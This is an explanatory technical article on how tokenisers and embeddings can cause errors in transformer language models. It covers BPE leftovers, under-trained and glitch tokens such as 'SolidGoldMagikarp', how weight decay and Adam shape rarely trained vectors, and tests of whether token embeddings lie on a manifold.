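# Invalid tokens and embeddings as a source of error in transformer language models

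## How text becomes tokens and vectors, and what can be invalid about them

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It computes only with numbers, so two steps first convert the text into numbers. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or short runs of bytes) and gives each one a token ID, its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model then replaces each ID with the token's embedding, a list of learned values from which all later computation starts. If the tokeniser splits a text badly, or if an embedding captures little of what its token stands for, the model works from false or missing information, however capable the rest of it is.

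A single space can change a model's answer. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fort awesome" and "fortawesome". Fort Awesome is a service that supplies icons and fonts for websites. A model correctly describes an icon library when the name is written with the space, but describes a fort-building game when the space is missing. A person would read both spellings as the same name, but the tokeniser turns "fort awesome" into ordinary tokens and has a separate vocabulary entry for "fortawesome", so the model starts from different vectors.

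### Building a vocabulary

Early neural translation systems had vocabularies of whole words, typically 30,000 to 50,000, and could neither translate nor produce a word outside the list. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, avoided this limit by adapting byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method Gage published in 1994. BPE starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges, and the vocabulary size is that number plus the number of starting symbols. BPE is now the most popular tokenization method in Hugging Face's Transformers software library, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 all use it.

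*Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson in Hugging Face's online course, demonstrates the procedure on a toy corpus of five words: "hug" (10 times), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The lesson works through three merges, and the fourth follows from the same counts.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | New token | The five words afterwards |
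|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g (20 times) | ug | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n (16 times) | un | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug (15 times) | hug | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p + un (12 times) | pun | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |

The vocabulary now has eleven entries, numbered in order: b (1), g (2), h (3), n (4), p (5), s (6), u (7), ug (8), un (9), hug (10) and pun (11).

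To encode a new word, the tokeniser splits it into letters and applies the merge rules in the order it learned them. For example, "unhug" is first split into u·n·h·u·g. Rule 1 joins u and g, which gives u·n·h·ug. Rule 2 joins u and n, which gives un·h·ug. Rule 3 joins h and ug, which gives un·hug, and rule 4 does not apply. The model receives the numbers for these two tokens, 9 and 10.

BPE never deletes an entry from its vocabulary. After the fourth merge, the pairs p + ug and hug + s tie at five occurrences each. Once the algorithm has merged both, every "ug" in the corpus is part of the token "hug", "pug" or "hugs", but "ug" remains in the vocabulary as token 8. A model trained on this corpus would never receive token 8 during training, but it would receive it if a user later typed "bug", which the tokenizer would split into b·ug.

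Sennrich and his co-authors had already noticed such leftovers. In their training text, every "safeguar" had become part of "safeguard". They found no such symbol in their test texts and suggested undoing the merge if one ever appeared. They also left infrequent pieces out of their translation network's vocabulary. The leftovers persist in large language models. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) surveyed the vocabularies of many released models and found "TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary, left over from the longer token "TheNitromeFan". In Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues found "rastructure", an intermediate step in forming "Infrastructure". Deleting the merge rule that produces the fragment doesn't solve the problem, because "Infrastructure" then splits into three tokens and the model fails on that as well.

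Most tokenisers split a text into words before they merge anything, and many attach a space to the word after it. The same word can therefore have two entries with unrelated numbers, one for when it appears mid-sentence and one for when it starts a text. The tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also allows a token to begin with a punctuation mark or a tab. One such token is "$PostalCodesNL". Land and Bartolo point out that putting a space before it is enough to split it into other tokens.

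### Bytes and characters

A vocabulary built from characters lacks any character that did not appear in its corpus. The toy corpus contains no "m", so the toy tokeniser turns "mug" into a catch-all "unknown" token followed by "ug", and the model receives the same input for "mug", "rug" and "tug". GPT-2's tokeniser avoids this by starting from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values, so 256 starting symbols cover text in any script.

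The drawback of using bytes is that a token can contain only part of a character. UTF-8, the most common scheme for storing text, uses one byte for each basic Latin letter, digit and common punctuation mark, and two to four bytes for every other character. The first byte of a longer character indicates how many bytes follow. In the usual hexadecimal notation, "é" is C3 A9 and the euro sign is E2 82 AC. BPE counts pairs of bytes without regard to where a character ends, so it may well merge E2 with 82. The resulting token contains the first two bytes of the euro sign, but these are also the first two bytes of the Indian rupee sign, E2 82 B9, and of several other characters. Only the next token shows which character the text contained.

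Only 243 of the 256 possible byte values occur in valid UTF-8. Land and Bartolo found some tokenisers with exactly those 243 bytes and others with all 256. Properly encoded text can never use the 13 extra entries. The tokeniser of StarCoder2, a model for program code, has the opposite fault because it lacks a valid byte, F1. When that byte occurs in an input, the tokeniser substitutes the end-of-text marker. This is worse than leaving a gap, because the model receives a false signal that the document is over.

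### From token ID to prediction

The input embeddings form a table with one row per token. To look up the embedding for token 10, the model reads row 10, with no calculation. *Chapter 42*, a university course text on tokenisers, describes a small model with 62 tokens and 96 values per token, so its table holds 62 × 96 = 5,952 numbers. The ten current models that Tang and colleagues tested have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens.

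The number itself is an arbitrary label, so "10" doesn't encode that "hug" starts with an h, has three letters or contains "ug". The model can use any of these facts only if training has put them into row 10 or into later layers that respond to that row.

The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a second operation transforms the result at each position separately. The layer adds its output to the vector it received. A faulty embedding therefore also affects later positions through attention, though context can dilute or correct the error.

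After the last layer the model has a vector *h* at the final position and needs a prediction. It uses a second table, the output embeddings, again with one row per token. The score of token *i*, its logit, is the dot product of *h* with row *i*: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products. The softmax function turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

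If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

The sum in the denominator runs over the entire vocabulary, so every output row takes part in every training step, even the row of a token that is never the right answer. An input row takes part only when its token occurs in the text, which is one reason training can leave some vectors unreliable. Some models, such as GPT-2 and Gemma, have tied embeddings, meaning that they use one table for both input and output. Llama 3 and the Mistral models keep separate tables. With tied embeddings, a token that never occurs in the training text still has its row changed at every step, but these changes reflect only its role as a wrong answer, not what it means when a user types it.

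### A tokeniser and a model with different training data

Developers usually build the tokeniser first, on a smaller collection of text than they use to train the model, and then freeze it. Many reuse a tokeniser built for another model. The vocabulary therefore depends on which strings were frequent in the tokeniser's training text, while the model learns its embeddings from different text. A string can enter the vocabulary without being widespread. Land and Bartolo traced several StarCoder2 tokens, including "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, to a single file of solutions to a word game.

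GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B give some idea of how much a mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's matters. Both models use the same tokeniser, which was trained on a text collection called the Pile. GPT-NeoX was also trained on the Pile, but OLMo was trained on other data. Land and Bartolo picked out the 993 most suspect tokens for each model and tried to make the model repeat them. They found 10 tokens that GPT-NeoX almost never produced, and 178 for OLMo. The models also differ in size and training method, so the data cannot explain the whole gap. However, the wider survey shows a consistent pattern, in which models that reuse a large tokeniser but are trained from scratch on different text are among those with the most such tokens.

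### Five kinds of invalid input

An unreachable token is a vocabulary entry that the tokeniser never produces from any text. Researchers can detect one by converting the token to text, tokenising that text, and checking whether the same ID comes back. Most result from configuration errors or from clashes between learned tokens and tokens that developers added by hand. The Command R models have over 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens that the tokeniser never produces from emoji in text. Because nobody can trigger such a token by typing, its bad vector does little harm. But the text it was meant for must be encoded some other way, which may be unfamiliar to the model. OLMo's tokeniser has more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks. Many of these tokens did appear in training, so text that was once a single familiar token is now encoded differently. Land and Bartolo traced this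 partly to a change in the tokeniser software.

Under-trained tokens are reachable but appear rarely or never in the model's training data, like "Ug" in the toy corpus. The best-known real case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", from GPT-2's tokeniser. Land and Bartolo confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that reuse the tokeniser, but did not confirm it in GPT-2. Whether a token is under-trained therefore depends on the model, so a list of bad tokens for one model can't be assumed to hold for another with the same vocabulary.

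A partial-character token holds only some of the bytes of a character, like the E2 82 above. It can have a well-trained vector if the character is common and the missing byte nearly always follows. Problems are more likely when the token appears beside bytes that rarely accompany it, or when the model produces it and then fails to complete the character, which leaves bytes that are not readable text. Land and Bartolo left these tokens out of their test for under-training because a token that does not convert to text cannot be used in an ordinary written prompt. Their totals therefore do not show how many of these tokens are under-trained.

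Valid tokens can also form a sequence that the tokeniser would never have produced. For a given text, the merge rules yield exactly one sequence, called the canonical tokenisation. Any other sequence that spells the same text is non-canonical. With the eleven-token vocabulary there are six ways to spell "unhug", since "un" can be one token or two and "hug" can be hug, h·ug or h·u·g; only un·hug is canonical. Non-canonical sequences can arise when software passes IDs directly to the model, or when a prompt stops in the middle of a word, because the tokens of the word's two halves often differ from those of the whole word. How much this disrupts a model has to be measured by experiment. Tang and colleagues use non-canonical sequences as a repair, replacing the ID of a faulty token with the IDs of other tokens that spell the same bytes.

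In the last kind, which is the hardest to isolate, the token is common, whole and canonical, and its vector serves well for most purposes but lacks something the task needs, such as the word's spelling. Tang and colleagues come closest to isolating it. They asked each of their ten models to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Between 15 and 29 per cent of the tokens that failed at least one task failed only the count, so the model could reproduce and spell them but got their length wrong. Tang and colleagues conclude that the failures are largely specific to particular tokens rather than a general weakness at counting, because at least 80 to 88 per cent of each vocabulary passes the same count. This is only partly convincing, as characters are easier to count in short tokens, which could make up much of the passing share.

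These five kinds overlap. The emoji tokens of Command R are both unreachable and untrained, and a byte fragment left over from a merge may be both under-trained and part of a character. "Invalid token" is a loose term for all of them, and the literature has no agreed term. Neither of the two common terms corresponds to just one of the five kinds. "Under-trained" describes a cause, while "glitch token" usually describes a behaviour. Tang and colleagues use "glitch token" for any token that fails at least one of their three tasks, but Land and Bartolo introduce glitch tokens as those nearly or entirely absent from training, and then prefer "under-trained" for their own results.

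Under-trained tokens and glitch tokens overlap only partly. Land and Bartolo typically find severe under-training in 0.1 to 1 per cent of a vocabulary, while the glitch tokens of Tang and colleagues make up 12 to 20 per cent. Much of that gap arises because Land and Bartolo use a very strict criterion, while the test used by Tang and colleagues is quite easy to fail. But some tokens clearly fail despite plenty of training. The start-of-text marker of AI21's Jamba model appeared throughout training, yet the model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million when prompted to produce it, because the marker only ever occurs as input. Land and Bartolo also warn that some tokens pass their repetition test but still cause errors elsewhere.

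"Fortawesome" is a glitch token in the behavioural sense. When Tang and colleagues replace its ID with the IDs of other tokens that spell the same letters, the model describes the icon library again. The text therefore contained enough information, and the fault lay in how the single token represented it. The example doesn't show whether that token's vector had too little training or unhelpful training.

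## Why rarely trained tokens end up with unreliable vectors

A language model's embedding tables start out filled with random numbers. At each training step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and a loss function measures how little probability it gave to the correct tokens. An optimiser then uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number, to adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a number's gradient is zero, that step provides no information about how to improve it.

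### Input embeddings

The gradient of a token's input row is zero in every step where the token is absent from the batch. Most optimisers use momentum, a running average of recent gradients, so the row can keep moving for a while after the token last occurred. If a token never occurs in the training text, its row keeps its random starting values unless something other than the gradient changes them.

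Weight decay often does. This common technique keeps a model's numbers small by shrinking them slightly at every step. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, and a decay strength λ, each step multiplies the row by 1 − ηλ. After *n* steps without the token, this fraction of the row remains:

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, 100,000 steps without the token shrink its vector to about 5 per cent of its length (a factor of $e^{-3}$). The learning rate usually falls during training, which slows the shrinkage. Since decay multiplies every value in the row by the same factor, the vector gets shorter but keeps its random initial direction.

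Developers apply weight decay in different ways, and the results fit the equation. Land and Bartolo report that OLMo v1.7 decays all its embeddings, and the input vectors of its untrained tokens are close to zero. OLMo v1 has no weight decay, while GPT-NeoX and Pythia decay only the weights used in a step, which excludes the embeddings of absent tokens. In these models, the vectors of untrained tokens don't approach zero. Land and Bartolo think the way decay is applied may affect how well a model learns rare tokens, but they knew of no systematic experiment on recent models.

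Most rare tokens do occur sometimes, so the question is how much training they get. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, estimated this for a run of 200 billion tokens, using token frequencies from a collection of Wikipedia articles. If a token makes up a fraction *f* of the text and each of τ steps uses a batch of *N* tokens, the expected number of steps in which it occurs is

$$\tau\left(1-(1-f)^{N}\right)$$

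A token that appears only once in the Wikipedia collection would get about 1,660 updates. The paper gives a figure of 1.66 billion for the most common tokens and concludes that the gradient signal differs by six orders of magnitude. That overstates the gap in updates, because the 1.66 billion counts occurrences, many of which share a step, and a vector can be updated at most once per step. With batches of 16,384 tokens, the whole run has only about 12.2 million steps. By the paper's own formula, the ratio of updates is about 7,000 to 1, which is still large. The rare token's updates would be about 7,400 steps apart, long enough for the decay in the example above to remove a fifth of the vector's length between updates.

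Jaiswal and colleagues found that rare tokens in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters had shorter embeddings than common ones, and that the rare embeddings kept shrinking during training while the common ones grew. They take this as confirmation that noise dominates the rare vectors. The equations do predict short vectors, but length alone doesn't show how much the model has learned about a token.

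Their other evidence comes from adding eight embedding tables to the model and feeding the tables' output into every layer. Loss fell by 9.0 per cent on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 2.4 per cent on the most common tenth. This supports the idea that rare tokens lack something the extra tables provide. It isn't a clean test of whether undertrained input vectors are the cause, though, because the change also adds parameters and gives every layer the token's identity again.

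### Output embeddings

Output rows, by contrast, get a gradient in every step. The loss at one position is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability. If $w_i$ is the output row of token *i*, $p_i$ the probability the model gives it and *h* the final hidden vector, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases}(p_i-1)\,h & \text{if } i \text{ is the correct token}\\ p_i\,h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

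In the earlier softmax example, the three tokens had probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token is correct, the gradients for their rows are −0.33*h*, 0.24*h* and 0.09*h*. The optimiser moves each row against its gradient, so the first row moves towards *h* and the other two move away from it.

A token that is never correct only ever gets the second kind of update. Under plain gradient descent, its row has moved by

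$$\Delta w_i = -\eta \sum_s p_{i,s}\,h_s$$

after training on all positions *s*. Two such tokens begin with different random rows, but nothing in the training text gives them different probabilities, so their rows move by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. As the shared movement grows, and as any weight decay removes the random start, both rows end up pointing away from the average *h*. The argument requires that average to be different from zero, since otherwise the pushes would cancel out.

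GPT-2 meets this condition directly, because it adds a constant vector, the final bias, to every *h*. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), many of GPT-2's longest output rows belong to rare tokens, including known glitch tokens, and longer rows tend to have a more negative dot product with the final bias. A negative dot product lowers the token's score by the same amount in every context. Many of the 141 glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins listed in 2023 don't occur in a nine-billion-token version of OpenWebText, a public collection modelled on GPT-2's training data. Land and Bartolo similarly describe the shared direction as a learned constant that keeps the scores of never-correct tokens very low, and they use it to find suspect tokens.

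The push weakens as it takes effect, because $p_i$ falls towards zero. But most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, so a weak but steady push can still produce a sizeable step. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) found that this running average, for an output row, is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. The row for a token 10,000 times rarer than another would therefore move about 100 times as far for the same gradient.

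This unequal scaling also moves the whole table. The gradients add up to zero for any vocabulary, as the three in the example do, so the average output row stays fixed under plain gradient descent, but it drifts under Adam. To test whether Adam was the cause, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained GPT-2-style models of 125 to 760 million parameters, half of them with a version of Adam that uses one shared running average for all tokens. The average row was 63 to 82 per cent as long as a typical row with standard Adam, and at most 3 per cent as long with the shared average. The shared average also raised the correlation between the embeddings and human ratings of word similarity from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55.

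Yet the models barely improved. Their average accuracy on standard tests changed by less than one percentage point, and in one setting the loss was slightly worse. A shift of the whole output table might do little harm because adding the same vector to every row changes all scores by the same amount, so softmax gives the same probabilities. Large shifts can still cause trouble during training, and *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) links off-centre output embeddings to scores that grow out of control. But a distorted embedding table is not in itself evidence of wrong answers, though test averages depend mostly on common tokens and could miss damage to rare ones.

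*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) had already proposed a way to weaken the push on rare tokens. The method splits the gradient of a rare token's row into parts and reduces the part that pushes the row away from the hidden vectors of contexts where a different token is correct.

### Tokens that can never score highest

An output row's position can also prevent its token from outscoring all the others, whatever *h* is. Suppose three tokens have output rows with a single value each, 1, 2 and 3, so their scores are *h*, 2*h* and 3*h*. The third token scores highest when *h* is positive, the first scores highest when *h* is negative, and all three tie when *h* is zero. The second token never outscores both of the others, so a system that always picks the single highest-scoring token will never produce it.

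The same happens in more dimensions to any row inside the convex hull of the others, the region enclosed by a skin stretched tightly around them. Such a row is a weighted average of other rows, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the largest of them. Some models add a separate constant to each token's score, which can allow an inner token to score highest. If the middle token gets an extra 1, its score is 2*h* + 1, which is the highest of the three whenever *h* lies between −1 and 1.

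Demeter and colleagues described the problem in small language models in 2020. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for unargmaxable tokens, which can never receive the highest score, and applied it to 150 released models. They found no such tokens in the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT. They did find some in 13 of the 143 translation models, all from one family with hidden vectors of 512 values. The affected tokens were mostly single characters or noise, and only two were word stems.

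The problem is rare because the vectors have so many dimensions. With 10,000 randomly placed rows, Grivas and colleagues expect no inner tokens once the vectors have more than about 30 dimensions. Current large models have thousands, so this limit probably doesn't cause their glitch tokens. A token can still be out of reach in practice if the layers never produce a hidden vector that favours it. Jamba's start-of-text marker may be an example.

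### Tied embeddings

With tied embeddings, training updates from the output layer also change the input vectors, so the vectors of all tokens absent from the training text point in a similar direction. The first layer might therefore be able to distinguish unused tokens from others, but would have little information to tell one unused token from another.

Even for ordinary tokens, the output role influences the shared row more than the input role does. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained a version of OLMo-1B with tied embeddings and found that about 70 per cent of the gradient signal in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side.

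Lopardo and colleagues also compared two released versions of OLMo-1B, one with a tied table and one with separate input and output tables. After the best linear alignment, the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the other model's output table and 0.53 with its input table. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two models used different versions of their training data, so tying may not account for the whole difference. In a more direct test, the researchers multiplied the input gradients by five during training. As expected, the tied table became slightly more like an input table and slightly less like an output table, but the changes were only 0.006 and 0.015, and performance didn't consistently improve.

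Tying matters mainly for smaller models, where a second table would make up a large share of the parameters. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, while those with 8 billion or more have separate tables. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2 as untied.

### Frequency and the length of a vector

Measurements disagree on whether rare tokens have shorter vectors, so length is not a simple measure of how well a model has learned a token. The disagreement arises partly because the measurements come from different embedding tables and training methods. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) found no relationship between token frequency and vector length in a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions.

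| Source | Vectors measured | Relation between length and frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Embeddings of a Llama-style 1B model | Rare tokens have shorter vectors |
| Lopardo and colleagues | Separate input table of OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens | Nearly all lengths lie between 0.8 and 1.0 |
| Lopardo and colleagues | Separate output table and tied table of OLMo-1B at the same stage | Length rises up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls for very common tokens |
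| Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk | GPT-2-style models with standard Adam | Correlation of −0.47 to −0.66 |
| Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk | The same models with a shared running average | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.87 |
| *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* | Output table of GPT-2 | Many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens |
| *Lost in Interpolation* | Embeddings of a diffusion language model | No trend |

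Some of these results are compatible. The negative correlations use raw frequencies, so they depend heavily on the few most common tokens, where the OLMo curve also turns down. The input vectors of OLMo-1B had hardly moved when Lopardo and colleagues measured their lengths. Even at 20,000 steps, their average cosine similarity with their random starting values was 0.87, against 0.56 for the output vectors. The sharpest contrast is in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, where changing only the optimiser reversed the sign of the correlation between the two sets of models. A short vector is therefore good evidence of missing training only if we know which embedding table it comes from and how the model was trained.

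*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found that embeddings of rarer tokens varied more during training in Pythia and SmolLM2 models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between variance and the logarithm of token frequency. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rare tokens' vectors change little. Adam's larger steps for rare tokens could explain the result. The finding doesn't cover tokens that never occur, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

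### What the layers do with an untrained vector

One might expect a vector that has shrunk to 5 per cent of its length to have little effect. But most current models normalise a vector before a layer's operations use it. A common method, RMS normalisation, divides the vector by the root mean square of its *d* values:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2+\varepsilon}}$$

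Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and a learned factor then rescales each value. If we ignore both, the vectors (3, −4) and (0.03, −0.04) give the same result, about (0.85, −1.13). A short, untrained vector can therefore enter the first attention operation at full size, with an arbitrary direction. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) makes the same point about an extra embedding that marks a pause. This embedding is about 0.4 times as long as a token embedding, but the model normalises it before use, "so only its direction matters".

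The constant ε limits how far normalisation can restore a decayed vector. Suppose a row starts with values of around 0.02 and decays to 5 per cent of that, or 0.001. Normalisation restores it to about 70 per cent of full size if ε is 10⁻⁶, and to about 30 per cent if ε is 10⁻⁵. After another 100,000 steps without the token, the vector would reach 5 per cent of full size or less with either ε. False information therefore stays at nearly full strength after moderate decay, but almost no information remains after extreme decay.

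The model adds the first operation's output to the original vector, as it was before normalisation. If that vector is tiny, nearly all of the sum comes from the operation's output, which mixes the response to the arbitrary direction with information attention has brought from earlier tokens. Most of the information available to later layers at that position may then come from context.

Jaiswal and colleagues expect a different failure, in which poorly trained tokens become indistinguishable. If two hidden vectors lie a distance δ apart and a layer magnifies differences by at most a factor *L*, its outputs differ by at most *L*δ. If the correct outputs lie *C* apart, the layer's error on at least one of them must be at least (*C* − *L*δ)/2. The inequality is sound, but it may be uninformative for vectors that decay has shrunk. Normalisation strongly magnifies differences between short vectors,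 so *L* is large for them and the guaranteed error can fall to zero. Two untrained tokens whose vectors point in different random directions could be easy to tell apart even though the vectors are meaningless.

All this follows from the equations and needs testing on activations, the values a model computes as it processes a text. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and labelled the 6,425 it failed to repeat as glitch tokens. They then compared attention and other internal values for these tokens with those for an equal number of normal tokens. The values were similar across normal tokens but scattered across glitch tokens. Qwen and Mistral models also showed differences between the two groups. In Llama 2 the gap was larger in later layers, especially layers 19 to 31, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small early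 disturbance grows as it passes through the model. They also use these differences to correct faulty activations.

Their experiment shows that failing tokens have unusual activations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an untrained vector. A fifth of the vocabulary, 6,425 tokens, failed their test, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed severe under-training for only 20 tokens in the related Llama2 7B, so most of the failing tokens probably had plenty of training. Late layers also help produce the answer, so their activations would differ between the groups just because one group's answers were wrong. A direct test would keep the token and the prompt the same and change only the length or direction of the token's vector.

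Even if such a test succeeded, it would not explain why the errors have the content they do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered correctly when a space separated "The" from "Nitrome". Without the space, the tokeniser produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry. They sorted the responses to 7,895 glitch tokens across seven models into five types. Spelling mistakes and random characters were the most common.

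Missing training can explain why a vector for "TheNitrome" holds no information about a game studio, but not why the model's wrong answer was about curry. The specific answer depends on which trained vectors happen to point in a similar direction to the token's arbitrary one, on the rest of the prompt, and on how the later layers respond. The same model trained from a different random start might therefore give a different wrong answer.

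## Whether irregular embedding geometry makes outputs unstable

An embedding can be treated as a point in space, so GPT-2's vocabulary forms a cloud of 50,257 points in 768 dimensions. Researchers often assume that such a cloud lies on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions, which is called the manifold hypothesis. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this on the input embeddings of four open models and concluded that it fails at some tokens. They predict that a prompt containing one of these irregular tokens will get a less stable response than a prompt with the same meaning that avoids it. If they are right, an embedding could cause errors even after plenty of training, because of where it lies among the others.

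The paper measures embeddings and no responses. Its prediction rests on a mathematical argument that irregularities in the embeddings carry through to the output.

### Manifolds, reach and fibre bundles

A manifold is a space that looks like flat space around every point if you zoom in far enough. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move within it. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold because a small patch of it looks like a piece of a plane. A figure eight isn't a manifold because its crossing doesn't look like a single line, however far you zoom in. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

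A manifold can still bend sharply, but its reach limits how sharply. The reach is the largest distance for which every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. The reach is small if the manifold bends tightly or if two parts of it nearly touch.

Some shapes have different dimensions at different scales. A long ribbon is two-dimensional up close but looks like a line from far away. The ribbon is a simple fibre bundle, a shape made by attaching a copy of a small shape, the fibre, to every point of a larger shape, the base. The ribbon's base is its length and its fibre is its width. Formally, Robinson and colleagues require a smooth map from the token space onto the base, and the map's matrix of derivatives must have a rank equal to the base's dimension at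 every point. They suggest that in embeddings the base may correspond mostly to signal and the fibre mostly to noise.

### Reading dimension from a count of neighbours

If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a plane the number goes up four times, and in *d* dimensions it goes up $2^d$ times. The number of tokens within radius *r* is therefore roughly

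$$N(r) \approx C\,r^{d}, \qquad \log N(r) \approx \log C + d\,\log r$$

On a plot with logarithmic scales this is a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. For a point on the ribbon, the slope is 2 until the circle reaches the edges and then falls towards 1. Robinson and colleagues prove that in a fibre bundle the slope cannot rise as the radius grows, provided the radius stays below the reach. A slope that rises within that range therefore indicates some other shape. For example, a point on the stick of a lollipop has few neighbours until the radius reaches the sweet, and then the count rises sharply.

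The test computes the distance between every pair of tokens and looks for changes of slope in the count of tokens around each one. A change significant at the 0.001 level rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token. A significant increase also rejects the fibre-bundle hypothesis, which the researchers test separately at smaller and larger radii. They illustrate the method with three symbols in GPT-2. The count around "#" follows a line with a slope of about 53, while "¢" has one change of slope and "$" has two, but none of these changes is significant at the 0.001 level.

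| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fibre-bundle rejections, smaller radii | Fibre-bundle rejections, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The flagged tokens make up between 0.10 and 0.14 per cent of each vocabulary. The other tokens may also be irregular, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it. GPT-2's list contains "laughable" and "Thankfully" twice each, so it may have 66 distinct tokens.

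Even if every neighbourhood is smooth, a test at the 0.001 level wrongly flags one token in a thousand on average. That is about 50 tokens in GPT-2, 50 in Pythia and 32 in each of the other two models, close to the numbers in the table. Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing, which should make false alarms rare, so whether the counts exceed chance depends heavily on that correction. There is some reason to doubt it, because the GPT-2 list has 24 entries with p-values between 0.0005 and 0.001, and uncorrected chance would produce about 25. The most extreme results are harder to attribute to chance. GPT-2's "Xan" has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and if the p-values are accurate, the probability of finding even one such token by chance in the whole vocabulary is about 1 in 700.

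The slope also depends on how densely the tokens are packed. Even on a perfectly flat plane, a token just outside a crowded area has few neighbours at first and then suddenly many as the radius grows, so its slope rises. The theorem avoids this problem because it concerns very small radii, but in a finite vocabulary, tokens have no neighbours that close.

Any finite set of points satisfies the manifold hypothesis if the manifold can bend without limit, because a smooth curve can pass through all of them. The test therefore needs a value for the reach, which limits how sharply the manifold can bend. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, a flagged token might lie on a smooth but sharply curved surface, and they expect unstable behaviour in that case too.

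Their argument that the whole vocabulary does not lie on a single manifold relies more on how much the local dimension varies than on the flagged tokens. At larger radii, the middle half of GPT-2's tokens have estimated dimensions between 8 and 32. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) had already used local dimensions to argue, without a formal test, that tokens lie on a stratified manifold, made of smooth pieces of different dimensions joined together.

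Some of the estimates are hard to interpret as properties of language. In Llemma, a model for mathematics, the median dimension at smaller radii is 4,096, the same as the dimension of the whole space. At that dimension, increasing the radius by 0.25% would multiply the number of neighbours by more than 27,000, so nearly all the neighbours must lie at almost the same distance. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions also have this property, so part of the structure may be left over from the embeddings' random starting values.

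### Ambiguous words

Jakubowski, Gasic and Zibrowius proposed in 2020 that singularities in word embeddings reflect words with several meanings. Suppose words about money form one surface and words about rivers form another. The vector for "bank" might then lie where the two surfaces touch, and that point would be a singularity.

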